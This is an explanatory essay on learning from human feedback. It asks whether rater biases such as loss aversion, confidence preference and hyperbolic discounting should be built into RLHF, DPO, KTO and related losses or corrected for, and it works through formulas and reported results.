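# Which human decision biases should count as preferences in learning from human feedback

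## What learning from human feedback assumes about its raters

Learning from human feedback means training AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems produce. Developers of chatbots and other large language models rely on it because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to two 2011 papers on learning from pairwise preferences. According to the survey, RLHF differs from older reinforcement learning because people define the objective and refine it during training, rather than a designer fixing a reward in advance.

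The people who supply the judgements (the raters) weigh losses more heavily than gains, trust a confident tone, and answer the same question differently when someone rewords it. Psychologists call these habits biases, and a system that learns from the judgements will pick up some of them. It isn't obvious whether it should. Some of these habits are mistakes that the raters would take back if you pointed them out, but others may be part of what people want. The training method has no built-in way to distinguish the two.

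### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts from a language model that has learned to predict text and that developers have usually tuned further on examples of good responses. Developers keep a frozen copy, called the reference model. Raters then see a prompt with two outputs and mark the one they prefer.

Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single score. For each pair, the penalty is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The penalty is small when the preferred output scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores lower. Fitting reduces the total penalty, which moves the scores towards an ordering that agrees with the raters as often as possible.

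The last step trains the policy, which is simply the name for the model under training. It generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. Chasing the score alone can wreck other things that developers care about, grammatical text among them. They therefore make the policy maximise

average reward − (penalty weight) × (KL divergence from the reference model)

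where the KL divergence measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible outputs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, lay out these steps along with a popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on the preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model, and under certain conditions it arrives at the same optimal policy.

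Once developers have trained a reward model, they no longer need the raters. The policy learns to raise the reward model's score, which reflects whatever the model learned from the raters' choices, good or bad.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, somebody has to assume how choices depend on scores. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

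Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs, and β is the rationality parameter, which measures how closely choices follow reward. (The penalty weight in the previous formula is usually also written β, but the two are unrelated.) If the rewards differ by 1, the rater picks the better output 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. When β is 0, the rater chooses at random.

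Suppose a rater perceives the reward of each output plus a random disturbance, and picks the output whose reward looks larger. Kaufmann and colleagues show that the formula follows if the disturbances have a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution. This psychological model assumes that raters know what they want but perceive it with random error.

Researchers usually leave β at 1. Choices alone cannot determine its value, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. Estimating β requires calibration questions for which the true reward is already known, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that most tasks have no such questions.

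Underestimating β is safer than overestimating it. Suppose a rater slips and picks the worse of two outputs whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the model gives that choice a 27% chance, so it is unsurprising. At β = 5, the chance is 0.7%, so the slip counts as strong evidence that the worse output is better. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that when a person chooses badly, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward stays among the best-fitting answers at any assumed β.

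For every β above zero, the formula makes the better output the more likely choice. If most raters consistently pick the worse one, the fitting procedure can account for their choices only by giving that output the higher reward. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) criticize a fixed β for treating every departure from reward as uniform random noise. Their method varies β from one comparison to the next and lowers it where a bias seems likely.

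Besides the formula, developers rely on three assumptions that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*: each rater has a preference about the outputs, the rating task captures it, and combining raters who disagree recovers the true signal. All three plausibly hold when a rater chooses between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. The paper's concern is with value-laden or ambiguous material, where a rater may have no ready opinion or may interpret "helpful" in their own way. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) identifies a further assumption, that judgements do not depend on how they are elicited. If any annotator, wording or context is as good as any other, then one judgement per pair is enough, and many developers normally collect only one.

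### Error, bias and preference

Raters' choices can deviate from their true reward, either at random or consistently in one direction. Two raters can also choose differently without either making a mistake, because they want different things.

Random error makes people answer the same question differently on different days for no reason worth modelling. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this on a small scale. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The Bradley-Terry model predicts a lower rate for slight preferences,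 because chance has more influence when the gap in reward is small, but with so few comparisons the difference between the two figures could itself be luck. If every pair had the same gap and ties are ignored, raters who pick their favoured answer four times out of five would repeat their choice 68% of the time.

Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Hosking and colleagues, who found that people rating language-model outputs tend to favour assertiveness over factual accuracy. Raters need outside help to check a fact, but not to notice a confident tone. Because this bias is systematic, collecting more data does not correct it. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A reward model with β at 1 will score the wrong answer about 0.85 higher, and adding ten thousand raters with the same preference will only make that estimate more precise.

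When only a few raters have a given bias, the other raters dilute it but don't remove it. If a tenth of the raters lean one way and the rest don't lean at all, the average leans roughly a tenth as far as that group does, and hiring more raters in the same proportions doesn't change this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the biased raters are in distress, and derives from the Bradley-Terry model how their bias could survive aggregation and reach the policy. The argument is theoretical and uses illustrative parameter values that still need measuring.

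Raters can also disagree because their preferences differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too verbose. Neither user is mistaken, because there is no true reward that one of them has misread. A method that treats their disagreement as noise will produce a compromise that may suit neither.

These categories are hard to separate in a dataset. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) attributes raters' mistakes to lack of interest, fading attention, time pressure and bias, and a tired rater may well produce both slips and leans in the same hour. Length is the standard example. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) offers several explanations for why reward models score long answers highly. Raters may be rewarding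 informativeness, which often comes with length. They may generally like long answers. Or they may be too tired to evaluate the content and fall back on the rule that longer is better. The recorded choice is the same in each case, but only some of these explanations make it a distortion, meaning a part of the judgement that does not reflect what the person wants and that the system should therefore not serve.

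### Prospect theory

Psychologists describe most of the biases they list only loosely. A few have a mathematical form precise enough to put into a training loss, and those come from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of how people actually judge risky outcomes. Work on language models borrows the later version of the theory from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992).

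In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often the status quo. In the textbook model, they weight outcomes by their probabilities and pick the option with the highest average. Prospect theory therefore allows a person's choice to change when the reference point does, even if the facts stay the same. For example, patients and doctors respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", though the information is identical.

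A value function then turns gains and losses into felt value. For a change of x dollars from the reference point:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 · |x|^0.88 for a loss

The curve bends because the exponent, 0.88, is below 1, so each further dollar adds a little less value than the one before. A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5, and a gain of $200 has a value of 105.9, which is less than double. Tversky and Kahneman call this diminishing sensitivity. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion and gives a loss of $100 a value of −129.5, more than twice the size of the value of a $100 gain. Both 0.88 and 2.25 are medians from experiments in which people put a price on money gambles, and individuals vary around them. The theory also includes probability weighting, which means that people treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are and typically give extreme, unlikely outcomes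 too much weight.

Leave probability weighting aside and consider an even chance of winning some amount G or losing $100. How large must G be before a person with the median values accepts? The gain has to balance the loss:

½ · G^0.88 = ½ · 2.25 · 100^0.88

which gives G = 100 · 2.25^(1/0.88), or about $251. Someone who cared only about the average would take the bet at anything over $100. Loss aversion on its own would push the figure to $225, and the bend in the curve supplies the remaining $26, because the larger gain has to make up for its own diminishing value.

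We can't prove that the person who wants $251 is making a mistake, as we can with the "Linda problem", which Horter and colleagues use as their opening example. People read about an outspoken former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice, and most of them then judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and anyone who sees this will concede the mistake. But for the person who wants $251, losing $100 may hurt more than winning $100 pleases, in which case refusing a smaller prize reflects how they actually feel. Yet someone who turns down a $200 prize on these terms a hundred times has given up about $5,000 on average, and might well regret the policy on seeing the total. Loss aversion is therefore hard to classify as either an error or a preference, and much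 of the argument about training on human judgements depends on how it is classified.

### What a bias can do in training

People who propose to "include" a bias in training can mean very different things. Suppose a designer knows that raters lean towards confident text and adds this bias to the Bradley-Terry formula as a bonus b, so that the choice depends on how r(A) + b(A) compares with r(B) + b(B).

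After fitting both terms, the designer can discard b and train the policy on r alone. The designer includes the bias in the model of the rater, the assumed link from what a person wants to what they choose, so that it can be subtracted. The Google DeepMind paper calls this "inverting" a model of human behaviour. This method works only if the designer can tell r from b, which is far from certain.

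The designer can also keep the bonus and train the policy on r + b. The bias is then part of the training target, and users will get confident text because raters rewarded it. Ordinary RLHF does something close to this by default. Its formula has no b, so the learned reward includes the bias, and the policy is trained on it without anyone having decided that it should be.

The bias may also be useful only as an optimisation device and have nothing to do with what anyone wants. A loss function with a bend and a reference point may train better, for instance because its flat parts give little weight to examples that are probably mislabelled. Ethayarajh and colleagues borrow the shape of the prospect-theory curve for their loss, KTO, and much of their case for it is of this kind. They write of finding the right "inductive bias" for a setting, and they grant that a value function for money is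 "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

An assistant's advice can depend on which of these roles loss aversion plays. Suppose the raters all have the median values from 1992, and a user asks whether to take an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. If the designer has included loss aversion in the model of the rater and subtracted it, the assistant will advise taking the bet. If loss aversion is part of the training target, the assistant will advise declining. If loss aversion is only a device in the loss function, it affects how hard training pushes on good and bad examples but does not by itself determine the advice.

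Much of the dispute over human biases in training comes from confusing three questions: whether building a bias into the loss trains a better model, whether raters have the bias, and whether people want it served. If a loss based on a human bias trains a better model, the bias is useful for training, but it takes a further argument to show that people want it served. Likewise, if a model of the rater predicts choices better when it includes loss aversion, that shows raters are loss-averse, which was never in doubt. It doesn't settle whether to subtract the loss aversion or serve it.

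There are four competing views on what to do about these biases. The first is that they are part of how people value things, and that training should build them in. The second is that they are errors that make people's choices differ from what they want, so designers should model them and correct for them. The third is that a preference is whatever people still endorse once they have had the time and information to think it over. The fourth is that there may often be no settled preference behind a rating to recover.

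## The view that training should build human biases in

Developers want a chatbot to be useful to the people who use it, and people judge what they get as a gain or a loss relative to where they started. The first of the four views is that training should therefore aim for value as people perceive it. A developer who removes reference points and loss aversion ends up with a system that suits an idealised user better than real ones.

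*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) gives a medical example that shows the appeal of this view. Software helps a physician choose treatments for a patient with chronic pain, and a treatment reduces the pain from level 7 to level 5. The value of that drop depends on what level the patient considers normal. The median values from 1992 can be used to illustrate this, although they come from money gambles. If the patient's normal level is 5, the treatment removes a loss of 2, which is worth 4.1. If it is 3, the treatment reduces a loss of 4 to a loss of 2, which is worth 3.5. Neither patient is mistaken about their own pain, and software that counted every two-point drop as the same benefit would leave out something they both care about.

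Pairwise comparisons don't show whether an answer falls above or below a rater's reference point. Suppose her reference point is 0 and two answers have rewards of 3 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β at 1, she picks the better answer 88% of the time. She would do the same if the rewards were 1 and −1, because only the difference between them affects her choice. Yet she would be happy with either answer in the first case, while one of the answers in the second would disappoint her. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same amount to every reward for a given prompt changes neither the choice probabilities nor the optimal policy under RLHF, but does change how much value people perceive. A method can therefore fit raters' preferences perfectly without maximising the value they perceive. The proof assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards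 change. If raters' expectations for each prompt shifted by the same amount as the rewards, the perceived value would stay the same.

### Human-aware losses

To make the view precise, Ethayarajh and colleagues define a family of training losses that they call human-aware. Each scores an output by how people would value it as a gain or a loss. The definition starts with an implied reward:

r(x, y) = l(y) · log [ policy's probability of y given x / reference model's probability of y given x ]

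where x is the prompt, y is the output and l(y) is a positive scaling factor. If l is 1 and training has doubled the probability of an output, its implied reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The unit is the nat, a measure of information, and it takes the place of the dollars in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. No user ever experiences a nat. The justification is that once a policy is optimal under RLHF, and l equals the penalty weight, the implied reward equals the true reward apart from a shift that is the same for every output to that prompt. Earlier in training, it records only how far the policy has moved.

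Next comes the reference point, z₀, which is the average implied reward over some set of comparison outputs. The designer chooses the set. Finally, a value function v converts the gain or loss, r − z₀, into perceived value. It must never decrease, and it must be concave for gains, so that each further nat adds no more value than the one before. A loss is human-aware if it can be written as

average over the data of [ a · v(r − z₀) ] + constant

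where a is +1 or −1 for each example.

These conditions are loose. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't require the curve to bend the other way for losses, as it does in the standard theory, because Kahneman and Tversky found a minority of people who are cautious about both gains and losses. They don't require loss aversion either. A straight line qualifies, so a loss function can be human-aware while giving gains and losses equal weight at every size. Most exclusions come from the reference point condition. For example, conditional supervised fine-tuning attaches a "good" or "bad" marker to each training output and later prompts the model with the "good" one. It fails the definition because its loss function has no suitable reference point.

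In a comparison on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, two human-aware methods matched or beat two others at every size. The gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Ethayarajh and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether being human-aware helps, since both groups of methods are so varied. With two methods in each group, any other difference between the groups could explain the gap.

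### Why DPO and PPO-Clip qualify

Researchers had been using human-aware losses for years before the term existed. For a preferred and a rejected output, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β · log-ratio of the preferred output − β · log-ratio of the rejected output )

where each log-ratio compares the policy with the reference model. Read the first term in the brackets as the implied reward and the second as the reference point, which comes from a single output, the rejected one. The value function is then log σ, and a is −1.

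This curve is loss-averse. Going from 0 to a gain of 1 raises log σ by 0.38, while going from 0 to a loss of 1 lowers it by 0.62, so the loss counts 1.6 times as much. At a size of 3, the loss counts 3.7 times as much. The factor is 2.25 at every size in Tversky and Kahneman's function, so the resemblance is only partial. The curve also comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, and a logistic regression that predicts rainfall uses the same one. DPO's loss aversion in this sense therefore doesn't show that its designers captured anything about people.

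PPO-Clip, a common algorithm for the last step of RLHF, works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses an advantage A, which is how much better the token is than what the policy would produce on average at that point, and a ratio q, which is how much more likely the token has become since the previous version of the policy. It maximises

min( q·A, clip(q)·A )

where clipping holds q between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Set ε to 0.2. For a good token with A = 1, the score rises with q until q reaches 1.2 and then stays flat, so training gains nothing by making the token more likely still. For a bad token with A = −1, the score keeps falling as q rises, to −1.5 when q is 1.5 and to −3 when q is 3. Gains level off and losses don't. The reference point is the policy's own average, which the advantage already contains.

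PPO-Clip fits the definition less closely than DPO does. To make it fit, Ethayarajh and colleagues need its reward to be a log ratio between two probability distributions. They argue that a suitable pair exists, but do not claim that it is the policy and reference model used in training.

### Deriving KTO

KTO modifies Kahneman and Tversky's curve so that a language model can train on it. It also needs less from raters, who only mark single outputs as desirable or undesirable.

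The exponent of 0.88 causes numerical problems in training, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the power function with the logistic function σ. Both are concave for gains and convex for losses, but σ levels off at both ends, while the power function grows without limit. A parameter β sets how quickly σ levels off, so it measures risk aversion.

For the reference point, they assume that people judge an answer against everything the model might have produced. That makes z₀ the average log ratio over the policy's own outputs, which is by definition the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Two weights, λ_D for desirable outputs and λ_U for undesirable ones, take over from the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25. With r now the plain log ratio, the value of an output is

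v = λ_D · σ( β(r − z₀) ) if it is desirable

v = λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − r) ) if it is undesirable

and the loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is whichever weight applies.

Suppose training has made each token of a desirable 100-token answer about 13% more likely than it was under the reference model. The log ratios add up to r = 12. Let z₀ be 2, both weights 1, and β 0.1, the usual value in the paper's experiments. The value is σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1) = 0.73, so the loss is 0.27. An undesirable answer that training has made less likely, with r = −3, has a value of σ(0.1 × 5) = σ(0.5) = 0.62 and a loss of 0.38. Raising λ_U to 2.25 would raise that loss to 0.85 and make the gradient that lowers the answer's probability 2.25 times as large.

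The reference point matters when the policy improves its score through a change that isn't specific to the desirable answer. Suppose a change raised r to 12 on the desirable answer but also raised the average log ratio of the policy's outputs to 12. Then z₀ would be 12, the value would be σ(0) = 0.5, and the loss would be 0.5, the same as before training. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the policy can make progress only by learning what specifically makes the answer desirable.

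Computing the reference point z₀ exactly would mean sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased. According to the KTO paper, a person's reference point would be biased too, since people lean on the outputs they have judged most recently.

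The weights match loss aversion only roughly. In prospect theory, the coefficient applies to anything below the reference point, but in KTO the weight depends on the rater's label, so a desirable output that is currently below the reference point still gets λ_D. The two schemes agree only once training has moved every desirable output above the reference point and every undesirable one below it. Both weights also default to 1, which leaves no loss aversion.

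### How KTO performed

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models on public feedback data, splitting each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable output for KTO. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with good answers from the datasets. From 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better. Its lead was clearest when they skipped the usual fine-tuning on good examples. Without that step, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

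They also trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The model's win rate against the dataset's answers rose from 0.525 to 0.652 with KTO and 0.600 with DPO, though the 90% confidence intervals, nearly 0.04 either way, overlap. A version of KTO trained on only one output per prompt, and so on 72% less data, scored 0.631. That result is useful to developers whether or not they accept the psychology behind KTO, because they can collect a thumbs up or down far more cheaply than a comparison.

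Paid workers saw a larger difference than GPT-4 did. They compared 214 answers from each Mistral model with the dataset's answers and preferred the KTO model's 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%, a statistically significant gap. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because KTO maximises perceived value, while DPO maximises only the likelihood of preferences. But the workers were choosing between two answers, and by the paper's own theorem such choices don't reveal perceived value. A better optimiser of any kind could also have produced answers that people preferred more often.

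Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, have since applied the loss beyond text, to control tasks in which labels mark stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe. They keep the logistic curve and the reference point, and weight safe and unsafe stretches separately. They describe the weights as reflecting loss aversion, but set their ratio from the number of stretches of each kind and a tuning constant, not from any measurement of how much people dislike unsafe behaviour.

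Ethayarajh and colleagues call their family of losses "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, which engineers design around the limits of a chip, but they say that a simple loss isn't fully aware of human behaviour. They don't think one loss suits everyone, or expect the way people value money to carry over to text, and they leave open how to find the right loss for each individual. They conclude, however, that existing methods work "in part because they reflect human biases in decision-making", and anyone who uses their results to argue that training should build biases in has to rely on that claim.

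### Humanline and perceived probability

KTO uses the value function from prospect theory but not probability weighting. Ethayarajh and colleagues left the weighting out because, they argued, people never see the full range of a language model's possible outputs and their probabilities. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, put it back to explain why training usually works better online, where the policy keeps generating new outputs for scoring, than offline, where it learns from a fixed dataset written by other models or people. Online training is also slower and less stable, so developers would like to know what makes it work better.

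In prospect theory, people distort cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance of doing at least this well. A chance of a becomes

Ω(a) = a^γ / ( a^γ + (1 − a)^γ )^(1/γ)

where γ lies between 0 and 1 for most people, and a γ of 1 means no distortion. The weight on an outcome is the perceived chance of doing at least that well minus the perceived chance of doing better. Say a model gives an excellent answer 5% of the time, a decent one 75% of the time and a poor one otherwise, and count the first two as gains. With γ at 0.6, the excellent answer gets a weight of Ω(0.05), or 0.13. The decent one gets Ω(0.80) − Ω(0.05), or 0.46. The user judges the model as though excellent answers were more than twice as common as they are and decent ones much rarer.

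Liu and colleagues prove that training on a sample of outputs gives a good estimate of perceived value if the sample's distribution is close to the one people perceive. They argue that online training works because the policy's own fresh outputs are closer to that perceived distribution than outputs from a better or worse model. They also argue that a developer could get the same benefit from old data by selecting from it in a way that mimics human perception.

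Liu and colleagues derive clipping through a chain of approximations. Any particular long text has a tiny probability p, and almost nothing the model might write is better, so its perceived probability is roughly p^γ. This is a product over tokens, so one can imitate human perception by keeping or rejecting each token separately. The test compares q, the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, with a random threshold whose distribution depends on γ. Liu and colleagues then generalise the rule by adding a second threshold, so that tokens can fail for being too likely as well as too unlikely, and by allowing a wider class of threshold distributions. In the limit where the thresholds are no longer random, the model learns from a token only if q lies between a fixed lower bound and a fixed upper bound. With bounds of 1 − ε and 1 + ε, this is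 the clipped part of PPO. Engineers had introduced clipping only to keep training stable, but Liu and colleagues read it as a perceptual bias that the engineers had built in without noticing.

The last step of the proof weakens that reading. In the version of the rule that follows from human probability weighting, γ is at most 1 and the threshold is widely spread. The rule becomes clipping only when the corresponding parameters grow without limit, far outside the range that describes people, and the engineer can then choose any bounds. The proof places clipping in a broad family that also contains a rule based on human perception, but it doesn't derive clipping from anything psychologists have measured.

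Humanline makes two changes to an existing loss such as DPO or KTO. The first is syncing. Every k steps, after computing the loss and before updating the policy, the developer copies the policy's weights into the reference model, which then trails the policy by one step. This is meant to reflect how people's standards move as the model improves. The second is clipping, which Liu and colleagues apply to every token's ratio before it enters the loss. They found that a range of 0.22 to 4.48 worked best for instruction following.

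They tested this on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using GPT-4.1 to compare its answers with a stronger model's. Besides DPO and KTO, they used GRPO, a simplified relative of PPO that scores each output against others for the same prompt. The win rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Loss | Measure | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Length-controlled | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
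| DPO | Raw | 16.1 | 20.2 | 23.0 |
| KTO | Length-controlled | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| KTO | Raw | 14.1 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| GRPO | Length-controlled | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| GRPO | Raw | 12.6 | 18.1 | 18.8 |

On the length-controlled measure, online training was 1.3 to 1.6 times as good as offline training, and Humanline closed the gap for all three losses. With GRPO, it also trained more than six times faster than the online version. Liu and colleagues report that Humanline held up on mathematics too. On raw win rates, the gap nearly closed for GRPO and shrank by more than half for DPO, but barely changed for KTO. The best evidence for building a human bias into training therefore depends on length control, which adjusts scores to remove another bias, judges' preference for long answers.

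The data also has to be good enough. When Liu and colleagues trained a larger model, Gemma2-27B, with Humanline DPO on answers from the Llama model, its length-controlled win rate was 56%, compared with 66% from online training. With answers from a smaller Gemma model, it was 67%. They suggest checking beforehand how probable the data is under the reference model. They also concede that they only assumed people distort the probabilities of text as they do those of monetary outcomes, since measuring this over so many possible outputs is infeasible.

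### Prospect theory as the explicit target

In KTO and Humanline, prospect theory shapes only the training loss. A separate line of research trains systems to make the choices that prospect theory predicts people would make, which is the clearest case of treating a bias as a preference. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) presents algorithms for this kind of training and illustrates them on traffic signals. Lepel and Barakat later developed a method that scales better to large problems.

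Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of X, the total reward. In this work the system maximises

C(X) = ∫ w₊( P(u₊(X) > z) ) dz − ∫ w₋( P(u₋(X) > z) ) dz

with both integrals running over z from zero upwards. Here u₊ and u₋ are the felt sizes of a gain and of a loss, and w₊ and w₋ distort the probabilities. Without the distortion, the first integral is just the average felt gain and the second the average felt loss. Because of the distortion, the algorithm has to estimate the whole distribution of rewards, where ordinary methods need only the average. The best policy may even have to act at random, since a system that overweights small chances can value a lottery between two actions above either action on its own.

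Lepel and Barakat show the effect in two small games. In the first, the system can take 2 for certain or an even chance of 5 or nothing. In the second, the same amounts are losses. They use an exponent of 0.6 and a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.5, and they also make the system underweight the even chance. Without that underweighting, the certain 2 has a value of 2^0.6 = 1.52 and the gamble has a value of half of 5^0.6, or 1.31, so the system takes the certain gain. With losses, the values are −3.79 for the certain loss and −3.28 for the gamble, so it gambles. Trained systems behaved this way, avoiding risk with gains and taking it with losses, as people often do. In both games, the chosen option yields half a unit less on average than the alternative. In this calculation, the exponent alone produces both choices, because the loss-aversion coefficient applies only to the second game and multiplies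 both options there equally.

Such choices, like that of the person who wants $251 before risking $100, could reflect real feelings or a mistake, and the algorithm can't help decide which. Lepel and Barakat assume that the designer already knows the value and weighting functions from surveys or behavioural studies. They leave learning these functions from feedback to future work.

Lepel and Barakat's pain example shows that the case for building in human biases depends on which part of prospect theory a designer uses. They expect a system trained this way to prescribe opioids when pain is far above the patient's normal level, and to move away from them as the risk of dependency grows, because it overweights rare catastrophes. The first tendency is easy to defend because it follows from how the patient feels. The second is harder to defend because, with γ at 0.6, the system would treat a 5%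 chance of dependency as 13%, and a patient who asked for advice would presumably want it based on 5%. A defender could answer that someone who knows the odds may still dread the rare outcome more than its probability warrants, and that the dread is part of what they would have to live with. But this answer applies only to patients who still feel that dread after being told the odds. Lepel and Barakat themselves warn that functions learned from data could reinforce undesirable biases, and that others could use such models of behaviour to manipulate people.

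## The view that biases are errors to be corrected for

On the second of the four views, a patient who treats a 5% risk of dependency as though it were 13% is making an error that may lead her to turn down the treatment that would suit her best. People's choices reflect their aims imperfectly, so a developer should work out which aims would have produced the observed choices and train the system to serve those aims.

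The Bradley-Terry model covers only random errors, so errors in a consistent direction need their own model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system that treats every departure from a person's aims as random noise would infer from the daily smoking that this person wants to smoke, so it would predict their behavior very well but be wrong about what they value.

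### Inferring aims from flawed choices

Evans and colleagues model two flaws, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A person who discounts hyperbolically values a reward after a delay d at 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth, where k measures their impatience. If k is 1 and d is in days, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which they value at $55. They also prefer $110 in 31 days (valued at $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (valued at $3.23). But when day 30 arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. Someone who discounted at a constant rate would not reverse their preference this way.

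The paper's main example is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets off on the shortest route to the cafe, passes the second donut branch on the way and goes in. If she had simply wanted a donut, she would have gone to the first branch, which was nearer, and if she had simply wanted the cafe, she would have kept walking. Her route makes sense if she discounts hyperbolically and doesn't foresee the effect. Suppose the cafe is worth 15 to her and a donut 10, and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps to it (a discount rate k of 1). At the start, the cafe is six steps away and has a discounted value of 15/7, or 2.14, while the donut is four steps away and has a discounted value of 10/5, or 2. One step from the donut store, the donut's discounted value is 5 and the cafe's is only 3.75. Beth has the same tastes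 and discounts the same way, but she foresees the effect, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues run this reasoning backwards. Their program models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, their impatience, their self-knowledge and how randomly they act. It weights each one by how likely that person would have been to walk the observed route. From Alice's route, the program infers that she either acts very randomly or fails to foresee her own impatience. In the second case, she must value the cafe more than the donut, but not by enough to resist the donut.

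In a further test, a person ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, after taking Beth's detour. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that this person prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges also thought so. The judges' figure has a margin of 7 points either way, so they may have been evenly split, but neither they nor the program simply counted visits.

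The same route can also have several explanations. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have been walking to the noodle shop without knowing that it had shut. When people had no information about what she knew, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program reports how plausible each explanation is and doesn't pick one, which is honest but leaves a developer without an answer. (Whether more choices would settle such questions is a separate problem.)

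Evans and colleagues had to specify the possible biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn them from behaviour instead. They trained a network to imitate how a person plans, including any flaws, and inferred the person's reward through it. This could be more accurate than assuming the wrong bias. But a learned planner only approximates exact planning, and the approximation reduced accuracy by much more than learning the bias improved it. They concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, developers would need to combine learning with what psychologists know about particular biases.

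Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a person whose bias is modelled correctly can reveal more about their reward than a rational person does. In one of their examples, going after either of two prizes means risking a fall into a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever prize is larger, so an observer cannot tell which prize she values more. An optimist heads for the larger prize. An observer who knows she is optimistic can tell which prize she values more, but one who assumes she is rational will wrongly conclude that the prize is worth the risk.

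### Giving suspect choices less weight

Comparisons of chatbot answers don't come with a map on which to trace a rater's reasoning. Horter and colleagues therefore don't model how each bias works. They ask a language model, acting as a judge, to estimate the probability D that a bias influenced a particular choice. They then set the rationality parameter for that choice to

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

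where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. On their larger dataset, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A choice with D = 0.5 gets a β of 1/(1 + e³), or 0.047, while a choice with D = 0.3 gets 0.953. When the two outputs start with equal scores, the suspect choice moves them about a twentieth as far as the trusted one.

The judge has to estimate whether the rater's choice was biased, not just whether the question invites bias. A rater who answers the Linda problem correctly has given unusually useful feedback, and a method that distrusted every answer to tricky questions would discard it. Horter and colleagues tested this on their smaller dataset, which has only 21 test questions. Accuracy was 54.6% when the estimate was based on the rater's choice and 9.4% when it was based only on how strongly the question invited bias.

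In their main experiment, Horter and colleagues took questions from a published test for 29 cognitive biases and paired a correct answer to each with the answer that the bias would produce. Instead of human raters, they used simulated ones that preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They used these labels to train a reward model and then a policy, both starting from Mistral-7B. On 2,900 new questions, the policy chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for Mistral-7B without this training and about 1.7% for a policy trained with β fixed at 1.

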